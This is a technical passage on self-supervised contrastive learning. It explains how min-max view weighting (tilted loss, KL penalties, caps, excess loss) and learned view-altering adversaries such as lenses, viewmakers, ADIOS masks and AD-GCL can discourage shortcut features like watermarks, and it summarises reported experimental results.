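Some older methods for data with several views also learn the weights, but they *minimise* over them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Multiview Subspace Analysis by Self-weighted Learning*, compress data in which each image has several descriptions, such as a colour histogram and a texture descriptor. They reason that a view with a large loss carries less important information and should count for less. Leaving out a term that makes the views agree, their objective for the weights is

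$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{v} w_v^{\,r} L_v + \kappa \sum_{v} w_v^{\,r}, \qquad r > 1$$

Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that the weights sum to one gives $w_v \propto (L_v + \kappa)^{-1/(r-1)}$. With $r = 2$ and $\kappa = 0$, the shortcut pair gets a weight of 0.78, the useful pair 0.16 and the noisy pair 0.07. Without the exponent $r$, the shortcut pair would get all the weight. *Intrinsic Weight Learning Approach for Multi-view Clustering* (2019) describes the same problem for a plain weighted sum, where minimising over the weights selects only the best view unless a penalty spreads the weights.

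Giving more weight to views with low loss makes sense if a high loss means that a view is corrupted. In pretraining, though, a low loss may mean that the encoder is relying on a watermark. Minimising over the weights also creates a feedback loop in which the encoder trains mostly on the easy view, its loss there falls further, and the view gains more weight. Under the min-max objective, training on a view instead tends to reduce its weight by lowering its loss, but only while the loss can still fall.

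*Incremental Minimax Optimization based Fuzzy Clustering for Large Multi-view Data* (2016) also uses a min-max objective, for multi-view clustering. It multiplies each view's cost by $w_v^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and maximises over the weights. If the $w_v$ sum to one, the multipliers at the maximum are proportional to $L_v^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they are proportional to the losses, so the noisy pair gets 66% of the total and the useful pair gets 29%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the weight again goes to the view with the highest loss.

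### A penalty on uneven weights

A more common way to prevent collapse is to charge the adversary for moving away from equal weights. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform weights $u = (1/V, \dots, 1/V)$:

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{v} w_v L_v - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, u), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, u) = \sum_{v} w_v \log (V w_v)$$

The divergence is zero for equal weights and $\log V$ if one view has all the weight. The number $\tau > 0$ is the *weighting temperature*, which is separate from the contrastive temperature inside InfoNCE. To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the weights sum to one and set the derivative with respect to each $w_v$ to zero:

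$$L_v - \tau \log (V w_v) - \tau - \mu = 0$$

The terms $\tau$ and $\mu$ are the same for every view, so $\log w_v$ equals $L_v/\tau$ plus a constant. Normalising gives the best weights $w^{*}$, and substituting these back into the objective gives its value $T_\tau$:

$$w^{*}_v = \frac{\exp(L_v/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(L_j/\tau)}, \qquad T_\tau = \tau \log \left( \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v} \exp(L_v/\tau) \right)$$

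Rearranging the definitions shows that any other weights $w$ score exactly $\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w^{*})$ less than $T_\tau$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $w^{*}$ attains the maximum.

The function $T_\tau$ is the *tilted loss*. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) studies it with $t = 1/\tau$ and individual examples in place of views, and shows that its gradient is the average of the individual gradients with weights $w^{*}$. A developer can therefore minimise $T_\tau$ with an ordinary optimiser, without storing any weights. *Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to combine text, speech and images of printed text. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) relates the tilted loss to the entropic risk measure of mathematical finance, which also penalises large losses exponentially.

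The tilted loss approaches the average loss as $\tau$ grows and the maximum loss as $\tau$ shrinks. It lies between the maximum minus $\tau \log V$ and the maximum. The results for the three pairs of views are as follows.

| Weighting temperature | Shortcut weight | Useful weight | Noisy weight | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.53 |
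| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.19 |

Lowering the temperature takes weight away from the shortcut. But the useful pair never gets more than the one-third it would have under equal weights, because the noisy pair always has the higher loss.

For generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that lowering $\tau$ never raises the maximum loss of the resulting model or lowers its average loss. A developer who lowers $\tau$ to improve the worst view should therefore expect higher loss on the others. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

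A negative tilt has the opposite effect. The weights become proportional to $\exp(-L_v/\lvert\tau\rvert)$, which is the result of minimising over the weights with the same KL penalty. At $\tau = -1$, the shortcut pair gets 0.64, the useful pair 0.29 and the noisy pair 0.08.

### How the weights drift during training

Instead of computing the weights afresh from the current losses, a developer can update them a little at every training step:

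$$w_v \leftarrow \frac{w_v \exp(\eta L_v)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(\eta L_j)}$$

The step size is $\eta$. Sagawa and colleagues alternate this kind of update with steps on the model when they weight groups of labelled data. *REMIND* (2026) uses a similar alternation on medical data where patients are missing different modalities. It groups samples by their combination of modalities, which comes close to weighting views, but it does not weight several views of one patient.

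A gradual update is much less sensitive to random changes in the loss. When the weights are recomputed from each batch at $\tau = 0.1$, a random rise of 0.1 in one view's loss multiplies that view's weight relative to the others by 2.7. A gradual update with $\eta = 0.01$ increases it by only 0.1%, and random rises and falls tend to cancel over many steps.

A lasting difference in loss accumulates, because the ratio between two weights grows by a factor of $\exp(\eta(L_a - L_b))$ at every step. The losses of the noisy and useful pairs differ by 1.3, so with $\eta = 0.01$ the factor is only 1.013, but after 1,000 steps it has compounded to $e^{13}$, or about 440,000. If the gap then reversed, the weights would take another 1,000 steps to become equal again.

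The update contains no penalty to stop this drift. Starting from equal weights, after $n$ steps the weights are proportional to $\exp(\eta n \bar{L}_v)$, where $\bar{L}_v$ is the average loss on view $v$ so far. These are the weights of the tilted loss at temperature $1/(\eta n)$. If the losses stay the same, the rows of the table above therefore also give the weights after 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 steps. A small step size delays the collapse but does not prevent it, and a short trial run may end before the collapse is visible.

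Adding the KL penalty to the update fixes this:

$$w_v \leftarrow \frac{w_v^{\,1-\eta\tau} \exp(\eta L_v)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,1-\eta\tau} \exp(\eta L_j)}$$

The exponent $1 - \eta\tau$ shrinks old differences a little at every step, so losses from much more than $1/(\eta\tau)$ steps ago have little effect. With constant losses, the weights settle at $w^{*}$. At $\tau = 1$, the ratio of the noisy pair's weight to the useful pair's would settle at 3.7 instead of growing without limit.

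### Floors, caps and divergence limits

A developer can also restrict the weights directly. A *floor* guarantees each view a minimum weight. If each of the $V$ views receives at least $c/V$, the adversary puts the remaining $1-c$ on the hardest view, and the objective becomes $(1-c)$ times the maximum loss plus $c$ times the average. A *cap* sets a maximum weight for each view. With a cap of $1/m$, the adversary spreads its weight evenly over the $m$ hardest views, so the objective is the average of the $m$ highest losses. A *divergence limit* lets the adversary choose any weights that satisfy $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, u) \le \rho$.

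The next table compares these with the KL penalty. It also includes a penalty of $\gamma \sum_v w_v^2$ with $\gamma = 1$, the adversarial counterpart of one that *Intrinsic Weight Learning Approach for Multi-view Clustering* discusses.

| Restriction | Shortcut weight | Useful weight | Noisy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KL penalty, $\tau = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Squared penalty, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
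| Floor of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divergence limit, $\rho = 0.33$ | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The cap looks best here because it gives no weight to the shortcut and half the weight to the useful pair. This result depends on having only one noisy pair. With two noisy pairs, a cap of 0.5 would put all the weight on them.

A floor prevents total collapse, but it treats the shortcut and useful pairs alike, and it has to be large enough to matter. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which weights sources of text for language models, sets aside a fraction $c = 0.001$ of the total weight at every step and splits it equally. With three views, that is a floor of 0.03%. Because each update starts from the previous smoothed weights, the useful pair would settle slightly above the floor, at about 0.05% with *DoReMi*'s step size of 1. At a step size of 0.01 it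 would settle at about 2.5%, since more of the weight added at each step would carry over to the next.

The KL penalty and the divergence limit lead to the same family of weights, proportional to $\exp(L_v/\tau)$, and they agree in the table. They respond differently when the losses change. If all three losses halve, the noisy pair's weight falls from 0.72 to 0.53 under the penalty, because the differences between the losses have shrunk. The weight stays at 0.72 under the limit, because the adversary still uses all the divergence it is allowed, which lowers the effective temperature to 0.5.

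Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an approximation that makes this explicit. Written for view losses, it is

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{2\rho}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is the variance of the losses under equal weights. For the three pairs it gives 1.07, close to the exact value of 1. As the losses draw level their variance approaches zero, and so does the effective temperature. Under a divergence limit, tiny and possibly random differences between views can then produce very uneven weights. The penalty avoids this, but a developer has to choose $\tau$ on the scale of the losses, which can change a good deal during training.

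### Subtracting the loss that remains

None of these restrictions helps the adversary identify which hard views are worth learning from. A high loss can mean that the encoder has missed something or that there is nothing to learn. Li and colleagues tested the second case by predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. Minimising the average loss gave a test error of 2.83, while a negative tilt, which gives high losses less weight, gave 1.10. Removing the corrupted examples beforehand gave 1.07. A developer should therefore use a negative tilt if high losses come from noise, but applying one to views would favour those that keep the watermark.

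The *excess loss* separates the two cases by subtracting the loss that a reference model reaches on the same view:

$$E_v(\theta) = L_v(\theta) - L_v^{\text{ref}}$$

Xie and colleagues use this quantity for their text sources. A view's excess loss is low if the encoder's loss on it is already low or if the reference model's loss is also high. It is high if the reference model has learned something that the encoder has not. Suppose the reference losses are 0.1 on the shortcut pair, 0.4 on the useful pair and 2.25 on the noisy pair.

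| | Shortcut pair | Useful pair | Noisy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Reference loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Weight by excess loss, $\tau = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Weight by excess loss, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The useful pair now has the largest weight at both temperatures. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are still almost entirely on one view, because subtracting a reference changes which view is the target but leaves the inner problem linear. This concentration should be less harmful, because the weight shifts to other pairs as the encoder learns from the useful one. The loss on the useful pair falls towards 0.4 and its excess loss towards zero. The raw loss on the noisy pair can fall only from 2.3 to 2.25, so under raw-loss weighting that pair would have the highest loss for the rest of training.

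The method depends heavily on the reference model. Suppose the reference was trained in the ordinary way and also relied on the watermark, so its loss on the useful pair is 1.0 instead of 0.4. The excess loss on that pair is then zero, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the weights become 0.51 for the shortcut pair, 0.19 for the useful pair and 0.31 for the noisy one. The adversary would favour the shortcut pair because the reference does as badly on the useful pair as the encoder does. Training a separate reference on each kind of pair might avoid this, since a model that never saw the watermark could not rely on it, but it would multiply the training compute.

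### When weights can discourage a shortcut

Suppose the encoder relies on a shortcut and its loss is at most $\varepsilon$ on every view. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the weighted loss is also at most $\varepsilon$, whichever weights the adversary chooses. For the watermark encoder in the horse example, $\varepsilon$ was 0.01. The weighted gradient is also no larger than the largest gradient on a single view, so the adversary cannot restore a training signal that has vanished on every view.

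Weights can discourage a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on at least one view. For a contrastive loss, this requires at least one pair whose views do not share the shortcut but do share something useful. If the views share nothing useful, the pair only adds noise.

The horse example shows how much effect the weights can then have. Suppose there are 20 kinds of pair, and the watermark is missing from one of them. An encoder that uses only the watermark has a loss of 0.01 on the 19 kinds with the watermark and 5.55 on the one without it, while an encoder that uses only the subject has a loss of 3.26 on all 20.

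| Objective | Watermark only | Subject only |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.29 | 3.26 |
| Tilted loss, $\tau = 1$ | 2.62 | 3.26 |
| Tilted loss, $\tau = 0.5$ | 4.05 | 3.26 |
| Maximum loss | 5.55 | 3.26 |

The average loss is much lower for the watermark encoder. The adversary reverses this ordering only at temperatures below about 0.76. At $\tau = 1$ the tilted loss is still lower for the watermark encoder, even though the pair without the watermark has 93% of the weight. Countering a shortcut that is missing from very few views therefore requires a low temperature, at which a single noisy view can also receive most of the weight.

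An encoder with enough capacity could learn both features and use the subject only when there is no watermark. Its maximum loss would also be 3.26, so the min-max objective does not require it to discard the shortcut. The objective does give a stronger incentive to learn the subject than the average loss does. If an encoder already uses the watermark, learning the subject lowers its maximum loss by 2.29 but its average loss by at most about 0.12. Learning both features would be good enough for detecting horses with a linear probe.

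If every view contains the shortcut, as all of Robson and colleagues' joint video views contained the soundtrack, the views themselves must change. Weighting is useful when some views lack the shortcut but are too rare to affect the average much.

### The adversary inside InfoNCE

InfoNCE already contains an adversary of this type, though it weights negatives rather than views. Wu and colleagues write the loss without the positive in the denominator, a common simplification. Multiplied by the contrastive temperature, here $\tau_c$, the loss for an anchor $x$ with positive $x^{+}$ is

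$$-s(x, x^{+}) + \tau_c \log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-} \sim Q_0} \exp\!\big(s(x, x^{-})/\tau_c\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity that the encoder assigns and $Q_0$ is the distribution of negatives. The second term is a tilted loss, with similarity to the anchor in the role of the loss. By the same derivation as before, it equals

$$\max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x^{-} \sim Q}\, s(x, x^{-}) - \tau_c\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)$$

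An encoder trained with InfoNCE therefore separates each anchor from a worst-case selection of negatives, each weighted in proportion to $\exp(s/\tau_c)$. Wu and colleagues state the result with a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, which makes the contrastive temperature $\tau_c$ the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. Lowering $\tau_c$ lets the adversary move further from $Q_0$.

Wu and colleagues use this to explain why contrastive learning tolerates *false negatives*, which are negatives of the same class as the anchor. The ideal distribution would leave them out. With ten equally common classes, its KL divergence from $Q_0$ is only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, so even a modest limit on the divergence allows it, and a model that does well in the worst case also does well on the ideal negatives. In support, they found on CIFAR-10 that the best temperature fell as they raised the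 share of false negatives. Tuning the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 also improved SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 from 81.05% to 87.91%. Two methods designed to correct for false negatives did about as well, reaching 88.20% and 87.46% with tuned temperatures.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the experiments. It bounds the loss on ideal negatives by the temperature times the measured InfoNCE loss, plus an error term. With cosine similarities, 512 negatives, a temperature of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the error term is at least 30, but the loss on ideal negatives can never exceed 2. The bound would need many millions of negatives to become informative, so it does not explain results from ordinary batches.

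Worst-case weights can also emphasise the wrong negatives. For the encoder that recognises only the subject, about 25 of the 255 negatives for a horse are other horses. If these false negatives have a similarity of 1 to the original image and the rest have a similarity of 0, the adversary gives the false negatives more than 99.9% of the weight at a contrastive temperature of 0.1, and about 45% at a temperature of 0.5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InfoNCE can put too much weight on the most similar negatives and on outliers. Their alternative, ADNCE, gives extra weight to negatives near a chosen level of similarity. ADNCE averaged 77.03 on a set of sentence-similarity tasks, compared with 76.81 for InfoNCE with a tuned temperature, which is a small gain for a method with an additional setting to tune.

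The adversary over negatives and the adversary over views can operate together, because each $L_v$ may itself be an InfoNCE loss. Changing the contrastive temperature then changes the size of the losses, and therefore the view weights, even if the weighting temperature stays the same.

Reweighting negatives and reweighting views counter different shortcuts, however. Reweighting negatives helps only if some negatives share the shortcut with the anchor. If each image has a unique watermark, no negative shares it, so only pairs of views that do not both show the watermark can discourage the model from using it. Reweighting views cannot discourage the use of a scanner artefact that appears in every view of an X-ray, but giving more weight to negatives from the same scanner can.

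## Training comparisons: adversaries that alter the views

An adversary that edits the views can remove a scanner artefact even if the artefact appears in every view of an X-ray. However, an unrestricted adversary can also blank out every view. No encoder can tell which blank views came from the same image, so the loss rises to that of pure guessing and the encoder learns nothing. As with weight collapse, the objective rewards this outcome.

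Researchers therefore either give the adversary a fixed budget for its changes or charge it for them. With a charge, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \; L\big(\theta; A_{\phi}(x)\big) - \lambda\, C\big(x, A_{\phi}(x)\big)$$

The adversary $A$, with parameters $\phi$, turns the input $x$ into an altered view. $C$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of change.

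The hope is that the adversary can remove shortcuts for a small penalty. Suppose that in the earlier horse photograph the watermark covers 2% of the image, the horse covers 40%, and the adversary incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ for each per cent that it hides. Hiding the watermark raises the loss of an encoder that relies on it from 0.01 to 5.55, an increase that exceeds the penalty if $\lambda$ is below 2.77. Once the encoder has switched to the horse, its loss is 3.26. Hiding the horse as well would add 2.29, which exceeds the extra penalty only if $\lambda$ is below 0.06. Any $\lambda$ between 0.06 and 2.77 therefore removes the watermark and leaves the horse. If the shortcut were the background, which covers the other 58%, $\lambda$ would have to be between 0.06 and 0.10.

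### Editing the image

Minderer and colleagues penalize their lens by the squared difference between the original and altered pixels. The lens has about a sixth as many parameters as the encoder, and its design makes it easy to leave an image unchanged. The two networks train at the same time. In most of the experiments, the encoder also trains on unaltered images so that it can handle both kinds.

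They first added two shortcuts to CIFAR-10 images and trained encoders to predict how far each image was rotated. One was a small arrow near a corner, and the other was a shift between the colour channels across the whole image. Both revealed the rotation. Probe accuracy was 81.8% without a shortcut, 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the colour shift. The lens raised accuracy to 76.8% with the arrow and 73.5% with the colour shift, and its output images no longer showed the cues. This is good evidence that an adversary can find and remove a shortcut that nobody specified in advance, although accuracy stayed 5 to 8 points below the clean result.

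The shortcuts in ordinary photographs are not known in advance, but the lens's edits are visible. It hid text and watermarks on the rotation task. On the relative patch position task, it mostly changed colour fringes at sharp edges, the cue that had surprised Doersch and colleagues five years earlier. On the jigsaw task, it changed colours towards the borders of the image.

The edits show which features make the pretext task easy, but some of these features are useful. On the rotation task, the lens also hid the heads and feet of animals. At the highest penalty on edits shown, $\lambda = 2560$, it altered a dog's eyes and nose, and by $\lambda = 320$ it was altering the legs too. Minderer and colleagues also compared this lens, trained on ImageNet, with one trained on video frames. The six photographs that the ImageNet lens altered most relative to the video lens all contained dogs, which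 are very common in ImageNet. An adversary that targets the easiest features to learn will tend to remove a dataset's common subjects as well as its watermarks.

To protect against this, they ran each image through the encoder with and without the lens and combined the two representations. They gave the ordinary encoder's probe two copies of the same representation, so that both probes had the same number of inputs. On ImageNet, the lens then improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points. The next table shows the simpler comparison, which uses one representation per image. When there is a lens, that representation comes from the altered image.

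| Pretext task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 45.9% | 46.9% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| Matching altered copies | 42.2% | 44.5% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Patch position | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Jigsaw | 34.6% | 38.2% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The lens helped in all eight cases, so the benefit does not depend on having two representations. Most of the gains are under a percentage point on Places205, a set of scene photographs not used in pretraining. The combined comparison shows a larger gain for rotation on Places205, from 39.2% to 40.6%, but only because duplicating the representation had lowered the ordinary encoder's accuracy from 41.3% to 39.2%. The combined representation was therefore less accurate than the ordinary encoder with a single representation.

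A rise in average accuracy is also weaker evidence of shortcut removal than the tests with planted cues, because altered images can help in other ways. Minderer and colleagues tested this by replacing the lens with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The attack improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.0 to 2.1 points, a large part of the lens's gain. On Places205, it helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. A trained lens therefore seems to remove something more general than the attack does.

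The choice of penalty for changing the image determines which shortcuts the lens can remove. The lens could replace hand-designed random colour removal, and on the copy-matching task it worked better without that step. But it could not replace the separate colour standardisation of each patch. Minderer and colleagues think this is because shifting the colour of the whole image incurs a large squared-error penalty. The grassy background in the horse example poses the same problem, because removing even a simple shortcut can incur a large penalty.

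Minderer and colleagues trained the adversary without labels, but they used labels to choose how strongly to penalize its changes to the views. For each task, they tried five penalty strengths and reported the one with the best accuracy on the labelled test.

### A fixed budget for change

Under a charge, the adversary can still make a very large change if the loss rises enough to pay for it. A budget rules this out. Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, trained a network that adds a perturbation of fixed total size to each input:

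$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon D\, \frac{V(x, \delta)}{\lVert V(x, \delta) \rVert_1}$$

$V$ is the viewmaker network and $D$ is the number of values in the input. The random noise $\delta$ makes the two views of an input differ. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values, so the average absolute change per value is exactly $\epsilon$. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the viewmaker can change every value by 0.05, or a tenth of the values by 0.5 and the rest not at all. Training alternates between updating the encoder to lower the contrastive loss and updating the viewmaker to raise it.

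SimCLR reached 84.5% probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the viewmaker's views, compared with 86.2% with hand-designed views and 52.0% with random noise of the same total size as the viewmaker's changes. Where the adversary places the changes therefore matters much more than their size. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the viewmaker partly masks images, which would hide regions much as cropping does.

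The size of the budget matters a great deal once it is too large. Tamkin and colleagues varied the budget on Pamap2, a set of recordings from sensors that people wore during 12 activities such as cycling and rope jumping. The best hand-designed views gave 74.6%.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83.0% |
| 0.05 | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% |
| 2.0 | 9.1% |

Accuracy rises over a 25-fold range of budgets, up to 0.5, then falls to roughly chance at 2.0, only four times the best setting tested. This is probably because the larger budget lets the viewmaker cancel the input. Tamkin and colleagues scaled these inputs to a standard deviation of 1, so if the values are roughly normally distributed, their average absolute size is about 0.8. A perturbation of average size 0.5 cannot cancel the input, but one of size 2.0 can, with more than half of the budget left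 for noise. The viewmaker can then blank out the recording, which the budget was meant to prevent.

The right budget also depends on the data and the other augmentations. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.05 worked better than 0.02 or 0.1. For speech, raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on five of seven tasks. When Tamkin and colleagues added the viewmaker to all of SimCLR's usual augmentations, 0.01 worked better than 0.05, probably because the two together made the task too hard. How the budget is defined matters too. When they applied it to an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4%.

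Most of these results measure accuracy and do not show that the viewmaker removed any particular shortcut. The speech experiments may be an exception. The learned views beat the best hand-designed ones by about 9 points on average over the seven tasks, and accuracy on spoken digits rose from 63.9% to 93.3%. But accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 97.1% to 88.3% on LibriSpeech, the pretraining dataset, and rose from 7.8% to 12.1% on another dataset, VoxCeleb.

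Tamkin and colleagues suspect that encoders identified LibriSpeech speakers partly by their microphone or background noise, and that the viewmaker hid these cues. This would explain why accuracy fell only on LibriSpeech, the collection used for pretraining. But they did not test whether the encoder could still detect the microphone, and accuracy on VoxCeleb was very low with every method, so the viewmaker may instead have hidden part of the voice.

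### Masks that follow objects

An adversary that masks images has a simpler choice, since it can only hide parts of the image. *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called ADIOS, which trains a network to divide each image into $N$ soft masks whose values sum to one at every pixel. The encoder is trained to match a view multiplied by a mask to another, unmasked view of the same image, while the mask network is trained to make this as hard as possible.

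Without a limit, the network could assign the whole image to one mask and leave the others empty. Shi and colleagues therefore charge it for extreme masks:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( L^{(n)}(\theta, \phi) - \frac{\lambda}{\sin(\pi a_n)} \right)$$

Here $L^{(n)}$ is the loss with mask $n$, and $a_n$ is the average value of that mask. The fraction $1/\sin(\pi a_n)$ is 1 for a mask that averages a half, 1.4 for a quarter and 32 for one per cent. It grows without limit as a mask approaches all zeros or all ones. With four equal masks and $\lambda = 0.5$, the average penalty is 0.7. If one mask covered 97% of the image and the other three covered 1% each, the average penalty would be 13. An encoder that guesses among 255 candidates has a loss of only 5.5, so the extreme masks would increase the penalty by more than they increased the loss.

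The penalty depends only on each mask's average value. It prevents empty and full masks but does not favour masks that follow objects, so any tendency to follow objects must come from the adversarial loss. On STL-10, the trained network tended to separate parts such as a bird's wings or a horse's face. On a set of small ImageNet photographs, it often masked whole animals.

Shi and colleagues also trained encoders with other masks, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives probe accuracy averaged over SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL.

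| Masks | ImageNet subset | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| Learned by the adversary | 59.2% | 86.0% |
| Random, hiding 75% of the image | 43.7% | 78.4% |
| Random blocks, hiding 30% | 46.4% | 80.7% |

Random masks greatly reduced performance, even when they hid less than a third of the image. Another test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes in which every object's exact outline is known. Masks that followed the objects gave a score of 0.373 for recognising which objects were present. When Shi and colleagues swapped the masks between images, the score fell to 0.332, below the 0.352 without any masks. Swapping kept the average masked area the same, so the drop must come from which parts the masks covered. The adversary's masks gave a score of 0.377, as good as the true outlines.

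The random masks imitate those of the masked autoencoder and BEiT, but the experiment did not test the full methods. Both include other components that suit random masks, such as a decoder or a fixed vocabulary of image patches.

ADIOS improved every baseline in the main experiments, but by very different amounts. With a ResNet-18 encoder on the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 55.9% with SimCLR and from 56.3% to 61.4% with BYOL. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because the encoder processes the image once per mask and Shi and colleagues used four or six masks. A version that needs less computation picks one mask at random for each step. On larger images, this version raised BYOL's accuracy from 74.3% to 80.8% and SimSiam's from 76.4% to 77.2%, but lowered SimCLR's from 77.5% to 76.1%.

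Shi and colleagues searched for the best penalty separately for each encoder, dataset and loss, and the chosen values ranged from 0.12 to 0.95. The best value may vary a lot between setups, or it may hardly affect the results, in which case the search picked values more or less at random. They also considered generating each mask based on the earlier ones, but found that generating them all together was sufficient.

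They tested for shortcuts using photographs with swapped backgrounds. If a model is less accurate when the new background comes from a random class than when it comes from the object's own class, its accuracy depends on the background.

| Method | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 67.1% | 45.9% | 21.2 |
| SimCLR with ADIOS | 68.0% | 47.9% | 20.1 |
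| SimSiam | 69.9% | 43.9% | 26.0 |
| SimSiam with ADIOS | 71.5% | 47.2% | 24.3 |
| BYOL | 71.3% | 45.6% | 25.7 |
| BYOL with ADIOS | 72.1% | 47.8% | 24.3 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that ADIOS depends less on misleading backgrounds. The drop in accuracy caused by such backgrounds shrank for all three methods, but only from 24.3 to 22.9 points on average. Accuracy also rose on two sets of background-only images, by an average of 2.0 and 1.4 points. The encoders had become slightly better at recognising both objects and backgrounds, so most of the improvement did not come from removing a shortcut.

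### Dividing colours and dropping edges

To test the InfoMin principle, Tian and colleagues trained a view generator with a different kind of limit. It can only recolour an image invertibly, pixel by pixel, so the three new colour channels together always contain the whole image. One channel becomes the first view, and the other two become the second. Two encoders learn to match the views, while the generator learns to make them hard to match.

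This rules out a blank image but does not preserve the information the two views share. If a generator put everything useful in the first channel, no information would be lost, but the encoders would have nothing to match. The trained generator usually removed too much of the shared information, and runs with identical settings gave very different results. Tian and colleagues attributed this to the generator's lack of information about the later task. They therefore added two classifiers, one for each view, to predict the labels of 5,000 images, and trained the generator to keep both accurate.

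The next table gives accuracy on STL-10. In every row, the final encoders were trained on the finished views without labels. YDbDr is a standard colour format that stores brightness separately from colour.

| View generator | Starting from RGB | Starting from YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 ± 0.2% | 86.6 ± 0.2% |
| Adversary only | 82.4 ± 3.2% | 84.3 ± 0.5% |
| Labels only | 79.9 ± 1.5% | 78.5 ± 2.3% |
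| Adversary and labels | 86.0 ± 0.6% | 87.0 ± 0.3% |

The adversary helped reliably only when combined with labels. Alone, it did slightly better than plain RGB on average, with a very large spread, and it made YDbDr worse. Labels alone also did worse than no generator, probably because they don't train the generator to remove what the views share. Using both gained 4.5 points over RGB, but converting the images to YDbDr gained 5.1 points with one line of code and no labels. On YDbDr images, the generator trained with both added only 0.4 points.

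A method for graphs comes with a proof about how much useful information survives. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Suresh, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning*, trained one network to match a graph with a copy that has lost some of its edges, and another to decide how likely each edge is to stay. Their method, AD-GCL, aims at

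$$\min_{T} \max_{f} \; I\big(f(G);\, f(t(G))\big)$$

where $G$ is the original graph, $f$ the encoder, and $t(G)$ a copy drawn from the distribution $T$ that the second network defines. In practice they also charge this network for the share of edges that it drops from each graph.

Their theorem explains what the charge is for. Leaving aside graphs that no encoder of this type can tell apart, it bounds the best encoder $f^{*}$ under the best adversary, whose copies are $t^{*}(G)$, for any later label $Y$:

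$$I\big(f^{*}(G); Y\big) \;\ge\; I\big(t^{*}(G); Y\big)$$

$$I\big(f^{*}(t^{*}(G)); G \mid Y\big) \;\le\; \min_{T} I\big(t(G); G\big) - I\big(t^{*}(G); Y\big)$$

The first line guarantees that the representation contains at least as much information about the label as the thinned graph does. The second limits how much irrelevant information the representation of the thinned graph can contain. A less constrained adversary can lower the term $\min_T I(t(G); G)$, which helps to exclude irrelevant information. But it may also destroy the graph's information about the label, which would make the first guarantee worthless. This would happen if the adversary could drop every edge and the label depended only on the edges.

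Suresh and colleagues argue that dropping a few edges is fairly safe for molecules, because many labels depend on small substructures that a few missing bonds may leave intact. This is true when edges are dropped at random, but an adversary drops the edges that help most in recognising the graph, and a distinctive substructure may be what makes a molecule recognisable. The theorem doesn't establish whether the adversary damages such substructures, because the information left in $t^{*}(G)$ depends on the label.

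Across 18 datasets of molecules and social networks, Suresh and colleagues report gains of up to 14% when the encoder trains without labels, up to 6% in transfer to other data and up to 3% when some labels are available. They also found that learned edge-dropping beat random augmentation at almost every perturbation strength, which suggests that the choice of edges matters as well as their number. These results don't identify a shortcut that the adversary removed, which an experiment with a planted cue could do.

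### Perturbing the representation

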